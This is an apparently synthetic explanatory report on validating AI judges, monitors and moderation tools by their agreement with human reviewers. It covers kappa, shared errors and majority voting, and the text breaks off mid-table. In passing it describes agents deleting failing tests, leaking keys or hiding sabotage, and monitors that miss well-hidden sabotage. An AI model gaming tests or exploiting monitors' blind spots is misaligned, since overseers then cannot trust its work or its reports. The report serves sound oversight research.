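# Judging AI Oversight Tools by Their Agreement with Human Reviewers

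## Oversight tools and how they are scored against people

An oversight tool is an AI system that checks the conduct or output of AI systems or people. Such tools exist because there is too much for people to read. A popular chatbot gives more answers in a day than its maker's staff could review, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software) can leave a record of its actions hundreds of pages long. Before relying on an oversight tool, people need to test it. They usually do this by giving human reviewers a sample of the same material and counting how often the tool's verdicts match theirs.

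This report covers four kinds of oversight tool. A *judge*, also called a grader or an LLM-as-judge, is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares outputs. A shop choosing between two versions of its customer-service chatbot might have a judge read both replies to the same complaint and pick the better one. A *monitor* reads records of an AI agent's actions and flags suspect ones. If a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, the monitor should flag that step for an engineer. An *auditing agent* probes another model for unwanted behaviour and reports or scores what it finds. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has released one called Petri, which holds long conversations with a model while simulating its users and software tools. It might simulate a user sliding into a delusion to see whether the model plays along. A *moderation system* checks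 what people post online and may, for example, hide a threatening comment under a video.

### A validation, step by step

Most published validations concern judges, but the procedure is much the same for every kind of tool. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests how well AI agents remember what happened during long tasks. The agents answer in free text, so no simple program can mark their answers. Instead, a judge built on the open model Qwen3-32B reads the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and outputs "yes" for correct or "no" for incorrect.

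To test whether this judge deserved trust, the researchers sampled 300 answers from the model GPT-5.2, fifty from each of six task areas. At least two people independently labelled each answer, working from the same three texts as the judge. A majority vote settled disagreements, with a third person brought in when necessary. This gave each answer a single reference label to compare with the judge's verdict. The researchers reported that the two matched on 92.67% of the answers.

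Each step involves choices that affect the final agreement score, including how responses are sampled. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, uses five styles of prompt, and its validation took 200 responses from each so that no style could dominate. Agreement was lowest on the covertly worded prompts, both among the three human annotators and between people and judges. A sample with fewer covert prompts would have given the same judges a higher score.

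How labels are merged can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge that scored 0.83 for agreement when matching at least one expert counted as success, but only 0.51 against the majority of the experts. Averaging has a subtler effect. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), three people rated each of 198 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and the judge was compared with their average rating. The judge tracked that average better than the individual raters tracked each other, which the paper notes is probably because averaging smooths out each rater's noise. A judge can therefore appear to agree with people more than they agree with each other, for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

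### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest score is *agreement*, the share of items on which tool and reviewer give the same verdict. These are the counts from AMA-Bench:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The judge and the human reviewers agree on 278 items (190 + 88), or 92.67%. Zhao and colleagues call this figure "accuracy", but that word is better kept for agreement with the truth, which human labels may not capture.

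Some of those matches would have happened by luck, since both sides answered "correct" about two times in three. *Cohen's kappa* takes the luck out:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each side gave its verdicts at random in its own overall proportions. The judge answered "correct" on 197/300 of the items and the people on 205/300, so by chance both would answer "correct" on 0.6567 × 0.6833 = 0.4487 of them. For "incorrect" the product is 0.3433 × 0.3167 = 0.1087. The two add up to Pₑ = 0.5574, and kappa is (0.9267 − 0.5574) / (1 − 0.5574), or about 0.83. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Many papers describe kappa in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, whose cut-offs are only a convention. On that scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial"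 and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is rare, as is normal for monitors and moderation systems. Suppose reviewers find 20 bad comments among 1,000. A tool that never flags anything agrees with them 98% of the time, but its kappa is zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in real data when it compared three language models that had labelled the same material. In one category, their percentage agreement was high but their kappa was low because the labels were so lopsided.

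Plain agreement is too harsh on a scale with several ordered levels, because it counts a near miss the same as a large disagreement. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement more the further apart the two ratings are. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge scoring the structure of proposed laws on five levels matched the human label exactly on only 66.7% of items, but its weighted kappa was 0.84.

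Where tool and reviewer both give scores, researchers often report a *rank correlation* instead. Spearman's version ranks the items once by the tool's scores and once by the reviewer's, then measures how similar the two orders are. With n items and no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, used it to choose a judge for Anthropic's tool of that name, which measures how often a model shows a given behaviour. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human order at 0.86, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 next at 0.75. They add that they had refined the prompts around the failures of these two models, which probably helped both.

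A constant shift in a judge's scores does not affect their correlation with human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imagined judge that marks everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ordinary correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Such a shift would be serious for a tool like Bloom, whose headline figure is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more out of 10. A judge that scored every transcript a point too high would inflate that share without changing its correlation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared scores in low, middle and high bands, and found the steadiest agreement in the low and high bands.

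### From MT-Bench to current practice

Later work on language-model judges repeatedly cites a comparison by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human votes on which of two chatbots had given the better answer, because collecting such votes was "exceptionally slow and costly". Six models answered MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The result was persuasive largely because of the second figure, since 85% looks like as much as anyone could ask of a machine if people agree with each other only 81% of the time.

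Both figures leave out ties, including cases where GPT-4's vote changed after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement also rises from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions each person departs from the common view 10% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, while a judge that always returned the common view would agree with each of them on 90%. A judge that beats the human figure may therefore be doing no more than reliably giving the majority's answer.

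The method has since become standard, though many researchers skip it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it the field's "reflex" in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, but they distrust it for subjective questions. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on machine-written text. AI judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared a judge with people.

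*Judge's Verdict* turns the MT-Bench comparison into a formal test. Han and colleagues had three people and 54 language models mark the same 1,994 answers against reference answers. To pass as "human-like", a model first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the averaged human scores. Its average kappa with the three people must then lie within one standard deviation of the average kappa between two people, which was 0.801. Twenty-three models passed, and four more, labelled "super-consistent", scored above this range. The range is imprecise because three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers.

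*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for chatbot habits that may foster unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or posing as a human. To validate their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, Huang, Zhu and colleagues had two of six annotators label each of 90 chatbot replies. The judge reached a kappa of 0.71 with the annotators, against 0.76 between the annotators themselves. They concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The pooled figures support this, but the judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86. In a second study, with 180 new replies spread evenly over nine kinds of violation, kappa was 0.65 between the judge and the annotators and 0.73 between the annotators. On flattery, the two annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time.

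Safety judges are also scored by their agreement with people. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The best judge had an overall kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus. Across all three judges, kappa on individual criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge can score near the human level overall and still do poorly on the behaviour that matters most.

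### Why people use it

The most obvious reason to use an AI judge is cost. The first EUDAIMONIA study needed 180 human labels, but the benchmark's results rest on more than 91,000 verdicts from the judge, which would be too expensive to collect from people.

The result is also easy to understand. A manager or regulator who has never heard of kappa can follow the claim that a tool agrees with experts nine times in ten, and can compare that rate with how often the experts agree with each other. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, treats the kappa of 0.82 between its two reviewers as the "practical ceiling" for its judge, whose kappa was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other.

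Comparing a tool's judgments with those of human reviewers catches gross failures. The smallest Llama model that Han and colleagues tried, with about a billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.005, so its marks were close to random. Capable models can also fail. When Huang, Zhu and their co-authors used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a reply was trying to prolong the conversation, it matched the annotators on 57.5% of comparisons, for a kappa of 0.18, while the annotators agreed with each other on 95%. Because people find this question so easy, the tool is almost certainly at fault for the disagreement, and a few dozen labels were enough to show it.

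A tool that agrees closely with its reviewers also repeats their mistakes, and when it catches something they missed, that counts as an error in its score. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with their four super-consistent judges. They could not tell from agreement alone whether those models judged better than people or merely oversimplified hard cases.

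## Why agreement is not accuracy

An agreement score compares a tool's verdicts with those of human reviewers, and both can contain mistakes. How much the reviewers' mistakes distort the score depends on how often the reviewers are wrong and how many of their mistakes the tool repeats.

### Shared errors count as agreement

Let t be the share of items that the tool gets wrong, r the share that the reviewers get wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever both are wrong they agree. They disagree only where one of them is wrong alone. The tool is wrong alone on t − s of the items and the reviewers on r − s, so

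agreement = 1 − (t − s) − (r − s) = 1 − (t + r − 2s)

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the same formula for any two yes-or-no classifiers. They note that agreement is easy to measure, but the error rates are hard to find without correct labels.

Suppose the reviewers are 80% accurate, so that r is 20%. Four possible tools would then score as follows:

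| Tool | Accuracy | Errors shared with reviewers | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Makes mistakes independently of the reviewers | 90% | 2% | 74% |
| Makes mistakes only where the reviewers do | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Copies every reviewer mistake | 80% | 20% | 100% |

In the second row, the tool's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. The tool is wrong on 10% of the items the reviewers get wrong and on 10% of the rest, so shared errors make up 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all items. When the four tools are ranked by agreement, the least accurate tool comes first and the perfect tool comes third.

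Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because companies often compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that is itself imperfect. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients. The new test is wrong about 8 of them and the older test about 15, and 7 of these mistakes are the same. The tests therefore disagree on only 9 patients and agree on the other 211, or 95.9%. A new test that made no mistakes would have agreed with the older one on only 205 patients, or 93.2%.

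Subtracting agreement from the tool's accuracy, 1 − t, leaves

accuracy − agreement = r − 2s

Agreement understates a tool's accuracy if the tool repeats fewer than half of the reviewers' mistakes, and overstates it if the tool repeats more than half. At exactly half, the two are equal. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four items. A classifier and the single model used to check it are each wrong on two items, one of them in common, so accuracy and agreement are both 50%. In the FDA's example, the new test repeats 7 of the older test's 15 mistakes, just under half, so its agreement of 95.9% is close to its true accuracy of 96.4%.

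An oversight tool can look much more accurate when it makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers it is compared with. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a hypothetical reference test that finds half of all typhoid cases and raises no false alarms. A new test that finds 80% of cases appears to find 80% if its misses are independent of the reference test's. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to find 96%. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors in the reference labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

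### How far apart the two accuracies can be

Agreement does limit how much the tool and the reviewers can differ in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on a share D of the items. If there are only two possible verdicts, one side is right and the other is wrong on each disputed item, and on every other item they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies therefore differ by at most D, and the difference reaches D only if the same side is right on every disputed item. The limit also holds with more than two possible verdicts, because items on which the two sides are wrong in different ways add to D without widening the gap.

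If a tool agrees with 80% accurate reviewers on 95% of items, its own accuracy lies between 75% and 85%. This suits a company that only wants a cheaper substitute for its reviewers, because the tool cannot be much worse than they are, but it also cannot be much better. A tool that was right 95% of the time could agree with these reviewers on at most 85% of items, so it would look worse than the first tool despite being more accurate. In the AMA-Bench validation, the judge and the human labels differed on 22 of 300 answers. The judge's accuracy must therefore be within 7.3 percentage points of the human labels' accuracy, however accurate those labels are.

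Agreement can support a stronger conclusion with an extra assumption. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove that a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its accuracy, provided that when a label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the error. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means the model must repeat fewer than half of the mistakes. The paper also derives an upper bound on human accuracy. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the average accuracy of a large pool of annotators is at most the square root of their average agreement with each other. Annotators who agree with each other 81% of the time are therefore at most 90% accurate on average. Under both assumptions, a model that matches their majority verdict 93% of the time is at least 93% accurate, and so more accurate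 than the average annotator, ignoring sampling error.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on artificial tasks where a rule determined the right answer. They then applied the method to published results on judging the sentiment of a text and the logical relation between two sentences, and concluded that several models were probably more accurate than the average annotator. But on real tasks, nobody can check the assumption about repeated mistakes without knowing the right answers, and that assumption is least likely to hold for a model trained on the annotators' labels.

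### When agreement ranks two tools correctly

Often the question is only which of two tools to use. The reviewers' error rate then affects both scores equally and drops out. Write the formula once for the more accurate tool and once for its rival, and subtract:

difference in agreement = (better tool's accuracy − rival's accuracy) − 2 × (rival's shared errors − better tool's shared errors)

The more accurate tool gets the higher agreement score only if its lead in accuracy is more than twice the difference in how often the two tools share the reviewers' errors. In the table above, the perfect tool is 10 points more accurate than the tool with independent mistakes, which shares the reviewers' errors in 2% of cases. Since 10 is more than twice 2, agreement ranks them correctly, 80% to 74%. The perfect tool is also 10 points more accurate than the tool that is wrong only where the reviewers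 are, but that tool shares their errors in 10% of cases. Since 10 is less than twice 10, agreement ranks them in the wrong order, 80% to 90%.

If both tools share errors with the reviewers to a similar degree, the excess is small and the comparison is fairly safe. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference test often had only a limited effect on the measured difference between two new tests. The bias was strong only when one new test's errors closely followed those of the reference test and the other's did not. A similar bias could arise when a company compares a judge trained on its reviewers' past verdicts with a general-purpose model that has never seen them.

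Wrong labels have reversed rankings in practice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) studied well-known image collections that contained wrong labels. The researchers corrected the wrong labels, then gradually removed correctly labelled images so that the originally mislabelled ones made up a growing share of the test. At certain points, pairs of models changed places in the ranking.

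### A rare-event example: 10,000 records

When bad items are rare, tools that differ only slightly in overall agreement can differ greatly in what they catch. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 records of its agents' actions, of which 100 show real misconduct. Its reviewers read them all, flag 60 of the bad records and raise no false alarms. The company then tests three monitoring tools. Tool X flags the same 60 records. Tool Y flags 95 bad records, including those 60, and nothing else. Tool Z flags the same 60 plus 35 harmless ones.

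| | Tool X | Tool Y | Tool Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers | 100% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| Kappa with reviewers | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Apparent precision | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| True recall | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Kappa with the truth | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, and recall is the share of bad records that the tool flags. Apparent precision is measured against the reviewers' verdicts, so Tool Y's 35 extra finds count as false alarms and its apparent precision is 60/95, or 63%. We can calculate its kappa with the reviewers using the formula in the previous section. By chance, Tool Y and the reviewers would both flag 0.0095 × 0.0060 of the records and both pass 0.9905 × 0.9940 of them, for a chance agreement of 0.9846. Kappa is then (0.9965 − 0.9846) / (1 − 0.9846), or about 0.77.

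A company that went by these scores would choose Tool X, which misses 40 of the 100 bad records, over Tool Y, which misses five. The ranking condition fails here. Tool X shares 40 mistakes with the reviewers and Tool Y shares five, a difference of 35. Tool Y makes only 35 fewer mistakes than Tool X, well short of twice that difference, which is 70. The limit on accuracy still holds, but it is little help. Tool Y disagrees with the reviewers on 0.35% of records, so its accuracy can differ from theirs by at most 0.35 points, and it differs by that full amount (99.95% against 99.60%). Because nearly all the records are harmless, this small difference in accuracy means catching 95 bad records instead of 60.

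Tools Y and Z have identical scores against the reviewers, although one is excellent and the other adds only false alarms. No formula applied to those scores can tell them apart. Similarly, the FDA says that when a new test agrees poorly with an older one, the new test may be better or worse, and there is "no statistical solution" for telling which. To find out, somebody has to re-examine the disputed records with better evidence.

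Medical testing has a real case like Tool Y's. Doctors have long diagnosed infection with campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, by growing the bacteria from a patient's sample, a method called culture. Culture misses some infections but almost never reports one that is absent. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* compared it with four newer tests on samples from 623 patients. When the researchers treated the culture result as the truth, infections that culture had missed counted as false positives for any newer test that found them. All four tests looked worse than they did under a statistical model that allowed for culture's mistakes.

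Agreement also depends on the share of bad items in the sample. The FDA takes its example of 220 patients and quadruples the number of healthy ones, without making either test better or worse. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but the share of the older test's positives that are also positive on the new test falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. A monitor tested on a sample with plenty of misconduct can therefore have quite different agreement figures on ordinary traffic.

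### Why choosing by agreement favours shared mistakes

So far the examples have only shown that agreement can mislead. There is also an argument that it will tend to mislead in one direction:

1. Reviewers make mistakes.
2. Some of those mistakes are systematic, meaning that reviewers tend to make them on the same kinds of item.
3. Developers choose tools, or tune them, for agreement with reviewers.
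4. So developers tend to end up with tools that share the reviewers' systematic mistakes.

Reviewers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are plausibly systematic. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for example, lists deference to authority and a failure to notice misinformation among the known biases of human annotators. A tool can learn systematic mistakes because they follow a pattern, unlike a tired reviewer's misclicks. If reviewers regularly pass any answer that cites an official-looking source, a tool can match them by doing the same.

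There is plenty of evidence that developers select and tune judges for agreement. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes both. The researchers labelled 540 outputs by hand and repeatedly revised the judge's instructions until its scores followed those labels more closely. They then compared two models as judges on 108 further outputs. Kimi had a weighted kappa of 0.71 with the human labels and DeepSeek only 0.35, so they chose Kimi, which also offered the best balance of agreement and cost. DeepSeek had scored 0.56 on the outputs used for tuning, so the drop probably reflected overfitting, and testing on fresh outputs was a sensible way to catch it. But fresh labels from the same people contain the same systematic mistakes, so this test cannot show whether a judge has learned them.

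In other projects, software tunes the judge. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses an optimiser that adds human-marked examples to the judge's instructions to maximise its agreement with the human marks. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten samples held back for testing. On completeness, disagreements of one step on the marking scale fell from seven to five. The scores do not show whether the judge or the annotators were right in those cases. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls agreement with human judgments a "central requirement", and the target named in its title is the annotators' observed behaviour.

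Companies do much the same. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, replaced manual grading of its AI agent with AI graders that people periodically recalibrate. Even when researchers don't tune a judge, they often decide whether to use it based on its agreement with people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers took this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark.

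When a developer changes a tool to remove a disagreement with reviewers, the tool becomes more accurate if it was wrong and less accurate if the reviewers were wrong. Agreement rises by one item either way, so the developer cannot tell from the score which happened. Choosing between finished tools by their agreement scores can also reward shared mistakes. If reviewers are 80% accurate, two tools that are both 85% accurate could score anywhere from 65%, if they share none of the reviewers' mistakes, to 95%, if the reviewers also made all of the tools' mistakes. When candidates are about equally accurate, the one that shares the most mistakes with the reviewers will score highest.

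This is only a tendency. Tuning may correct many more of the tool's mistakes than it adds, and the candidates may hardly differ in how many mistakes they share with the reviewers. The size of the effect depends on how many of the reviewers' mistakes are systematic and how good the tools already are.

### If the reviewers' mistakes are random

One reply is that noisy labels are good enough for choosing between tools. If the reviewers' mistakes are fully independent of the tool's, this is correct. The shared errors are then simply t × r, and the formula becomes

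agreement = (1 − r) − t(1 − 2r)

As long as the reviewers are right more than half the time, a more accurate tool always scores higher on agreement, though the scores understate the tools' accuracy. With reviewers who are 80% accurate, each extra percentage point of a tool's accuracy adds 0.6 points of agreement.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a related result under a weaker assumption. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true category, and that within each category the correct label is the most common one. A perfect classifier then has the highest possible agreement with the labels, equal to the share of labels that are correct. They also show that 1,000 noisy labels are usually enough to measure that agreement to within about five percentage points. In their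 experiments, choosing models by noisy labels improved results on images with artificial labelling errors and on clothing photographs with real ones.

This guarantees that a perfect tool ranks first, but not that the others are ranked correctly. If the reviewers in the earlier example miss 40 of the 100 bad records at random, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with them on 9,940 of the 10,000 records (the 9,900 harmless ones and the 40 they missed). A monitor that catches 90 of the bad records and raises 20 false alarms agrees with them on 9,938, on average. The useless monitor scores slightly higher, although it makes 100 mistakes and the other makes 30.

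The reviewers and the silent monitor make only one kind of mistake here, which is missing bad records. Even if they miss these records independently of each other, all of their mistakes fall among the same 100 bad records. They share 40 mistakes, but multiplying their overall error rates, 1% and 0.4%, would suggest that they share less than one. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier theoretical work for confusing independence within each true category with independence over the whole pool.

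The guarantee assumes that reviewers are as likely to miss blatant sabotage as well-hidden sabotage, which is also doubtful in oversight work. If they mostly miss well-hidden sabotage, a tool that also misses it will share far more of their mistakes than chance would predict.

### Majority voting among reviewers

A more practical reply is to use several reviewers and take a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than not, and they vote independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict. Three reviewers who are each 80% accurate give a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

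0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

So their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The majority of five such reviewers would be right 94% of the time. With nine, it would be right 98% of the time, and the reference labels would be almost as good as the true labels.

Voting removes reviewers' random mistakes, which a tool could not have learned anyway, but it does not remove the mistakes they all make. Suppose each reviewer is still 80% accurate, but half of each reviewer's mistakes fall on the same 10% of items, which every reviewer gets wrong, and the other half are random and independent. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding reviewers cannot raise that above 90%. With a very large panel, a perfect tool would agree with the majority on 90% of items, while a tool that made the reviewers' shared mistakes but no others would agree on all of them.

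Panels of AI judges, which some developers use in place of human ones, show how large the effect of shared mistakes can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. If the models had made their mistakes independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but with independent mistakes the expected number would have been less than one.

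A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6, the reciprocal of the correlation.

Newer and more accurate models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies hardly reduced this overlap. Combining leading models with weaker open ones did reduce it, because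 the two groups tended to be wrong about different things, but a vote among the three leading models was still right slightly more often than a vote of the larger mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

People seem to be more independent than this. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of sentences. That supports using several human reviewers, although the estimates are still well below ten and may be too high. Kohli treated the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

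### Tools that are much worse than the reviewers

Agreement is most useful when the tools are poor. A tool cannot share more mistakes than the reviewers make, so two tools' rates of shared errors differ by at most r, the reviewers' error rate. If the tools differ in accuracy by more than 2r, agreement is therefore guaranteed to rank them correctly, however their mistakes overlap with the reviewers'. With 95% accurate reviewers, the gap must be more than 10 points. The guarantee then covers a 60% accurate tool and a 75% accurate one, but not a 94% accurate tool and a 97% accurate one. With 80% accurate reviewers, the gap must be more than 40 points, so the guarantee covers only very unequal tools.

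As a tool becomes more accurate, a larger share of its disagreements with reviewers are due to the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are 80% accurate and a 60% accurate tool makes mistakes independently of them, they will disagree on 44% of items. The tool will be wrong on 32% and the reviewers on 12%, so a developer who treats every disagreement as the tool's mistake will be right nearly three times out of four. If the tool is 90% accurate instead, they will disagree on 26% of items, with the tool wrong on 8% and the reviewers on 18%. The same developer will then be wrong more than two times out of three.

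Once a tool is more accurate than the reviewers, it is right in most of its disagreements with them. This is true however their mistakes overlap, because the share of cases where only the tool is right, minus the share where only the reviewers are right, equals the tool's accuracy minus theirs. The agreement rate alone does not show whether a tool has become as accurate as the reviewers. In this example, it rises steadily from 56% for the 60% accurate tool to 68% for one that matches the reviewers' 80% accuracy and 74% for the 90% accurate tool. If the developer then tunes the 90% accurate tool to agree with the reviewers on everything, its agreement will rise to 100% and its accuracy will fall to 80%.

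## When human judgement settles the question and when it is only evidence

The arithmetic so far has assumed that reviewers can be wrong, but on some questions they can't be. If a company wants to know which of two replies a customer prefers, the customer's answer is the right one because the question is about the customer. The reviewer's error rate r is then zero, there are no shared errors, and the formula for agreement reduces to 1 − t, which is the tool's accuracy.

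On other questions, the right answer does not depend on what any reviewer thinks, so a reviewer's judgement is only evidence of it. If an engineer inspects a bridge and calls it safe, we have a good reason to drive over it, but the bridge could still be unsafe.

A reviewer's verdict settles the question if a sincere opposite verdict would have changed the right answer. Otherwise, the verdict is only evidence of the right answer.

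### Preferences, proofs and faults in code

Suppose Priya asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel, sees two replies and picks the shorter one. Unless she clicked the wrong reply by accident, her choice settles which one she prefers. If she had preferred the longer one, that would have been the right answer.

Priya's vote settles only which reply she prefers, and it is weak evidence of what other customers prefer. The votes in the MT-Bench comparison likewise settled only what those voters preferred. A preference also doesn't settle whether a reply is accurate. If the shorter reply gives the wrong deadline for a refund, Priya may still prefer it, and she will still miss the deadline. A developer who reports customers' preferences as "quality" has measured something other than what customers care about.

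A mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. A tool that rejected the proof in 1885 would have been correct despite disagreeing with the experts.

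A reviewer's judgement is only evidence of whether code contains a hidden fault. If a reviewer approves a payment program that drops the last payment in every batch, those payments will go missing whatever the reviewer believed. Running the program on the right input can often reveal the fault, and researchers can plant such a fault themselves so that they know the correct verdict in advance. People do settle what the program is meant to do, so there is no fault if the owner wanted the last payment held back for a manual check.

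The same monitor may have to be used for both kinds of question. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes two common designs. One gives a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether an agent leaked a key or deleted something it shouldn't have. The other, which Apollo used in its own comparison of models, rates severity from 1 to 10 under a written rubric. Whether a key leaked is a matter of fact, but whoever writes the rubric decides how bad a leak must be to score 7.

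### A policy's authors and its reviewers

Human judgement plays both roles when a written policy defines hate speech. Suppose a platform bans attacks on people because of their religion, and a user posts a comment ridiculing a religious belief. The policy's wording may leave open whether ridiculing a belief counts as attacking the people who hold it. The people who wrote the policy can decide that, and their decision determines both what the policy means and the right verdict on the comment.

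A reviewer who applies the policy has no such power, and can be wrong about whether a user quoted someone else's insult in order to object to it, or about what a slang word means in a particular dialect. If a hurried reviewer mistakes a quotation for an attack, the verdict is wrong because the policy hasn't changed. This is why platforms measure their own reviewers' errors.

Some posts also take longer to judge than others. *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (2025) found that people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose between two posts when both contained the same slur, an increase of roughly 40% over the median decision time. Three AI models tended to produce more reasoning on the choices that took people longer. A reviewer given the same few seconds for every post would have to rush the hard ones.

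It therefore matters whose verdicts a moderation tool is compared with. If the people who wrote the policy label a sample, with access to the full conversation and time to discuss it, the tool's agreement with their labels is close to a measure of its accuracy. Its agreement with contractors working through a queue is a much looser measure, even if they use the same policy and labelling form. A validation that describes its reference labels only as "human" omits what readers most need to know, which is who made the labels and under what conditions.

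### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Even people with full authority over a question may not have a single answer to it. A sarcastic comment can reasonably count as toxic or as harmless, and the instructions may not specify which reading to prefer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most validations hide it by making each rater pick exactly one label, a method called forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose collecting a response set from each rater, made up of every label the rater considers reasonable.

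Suppose ten people rate one sarcastic comment, and two judges each rate it ten times, since a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Result under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 5 | 2 | Not toxic, 7 to 3 |
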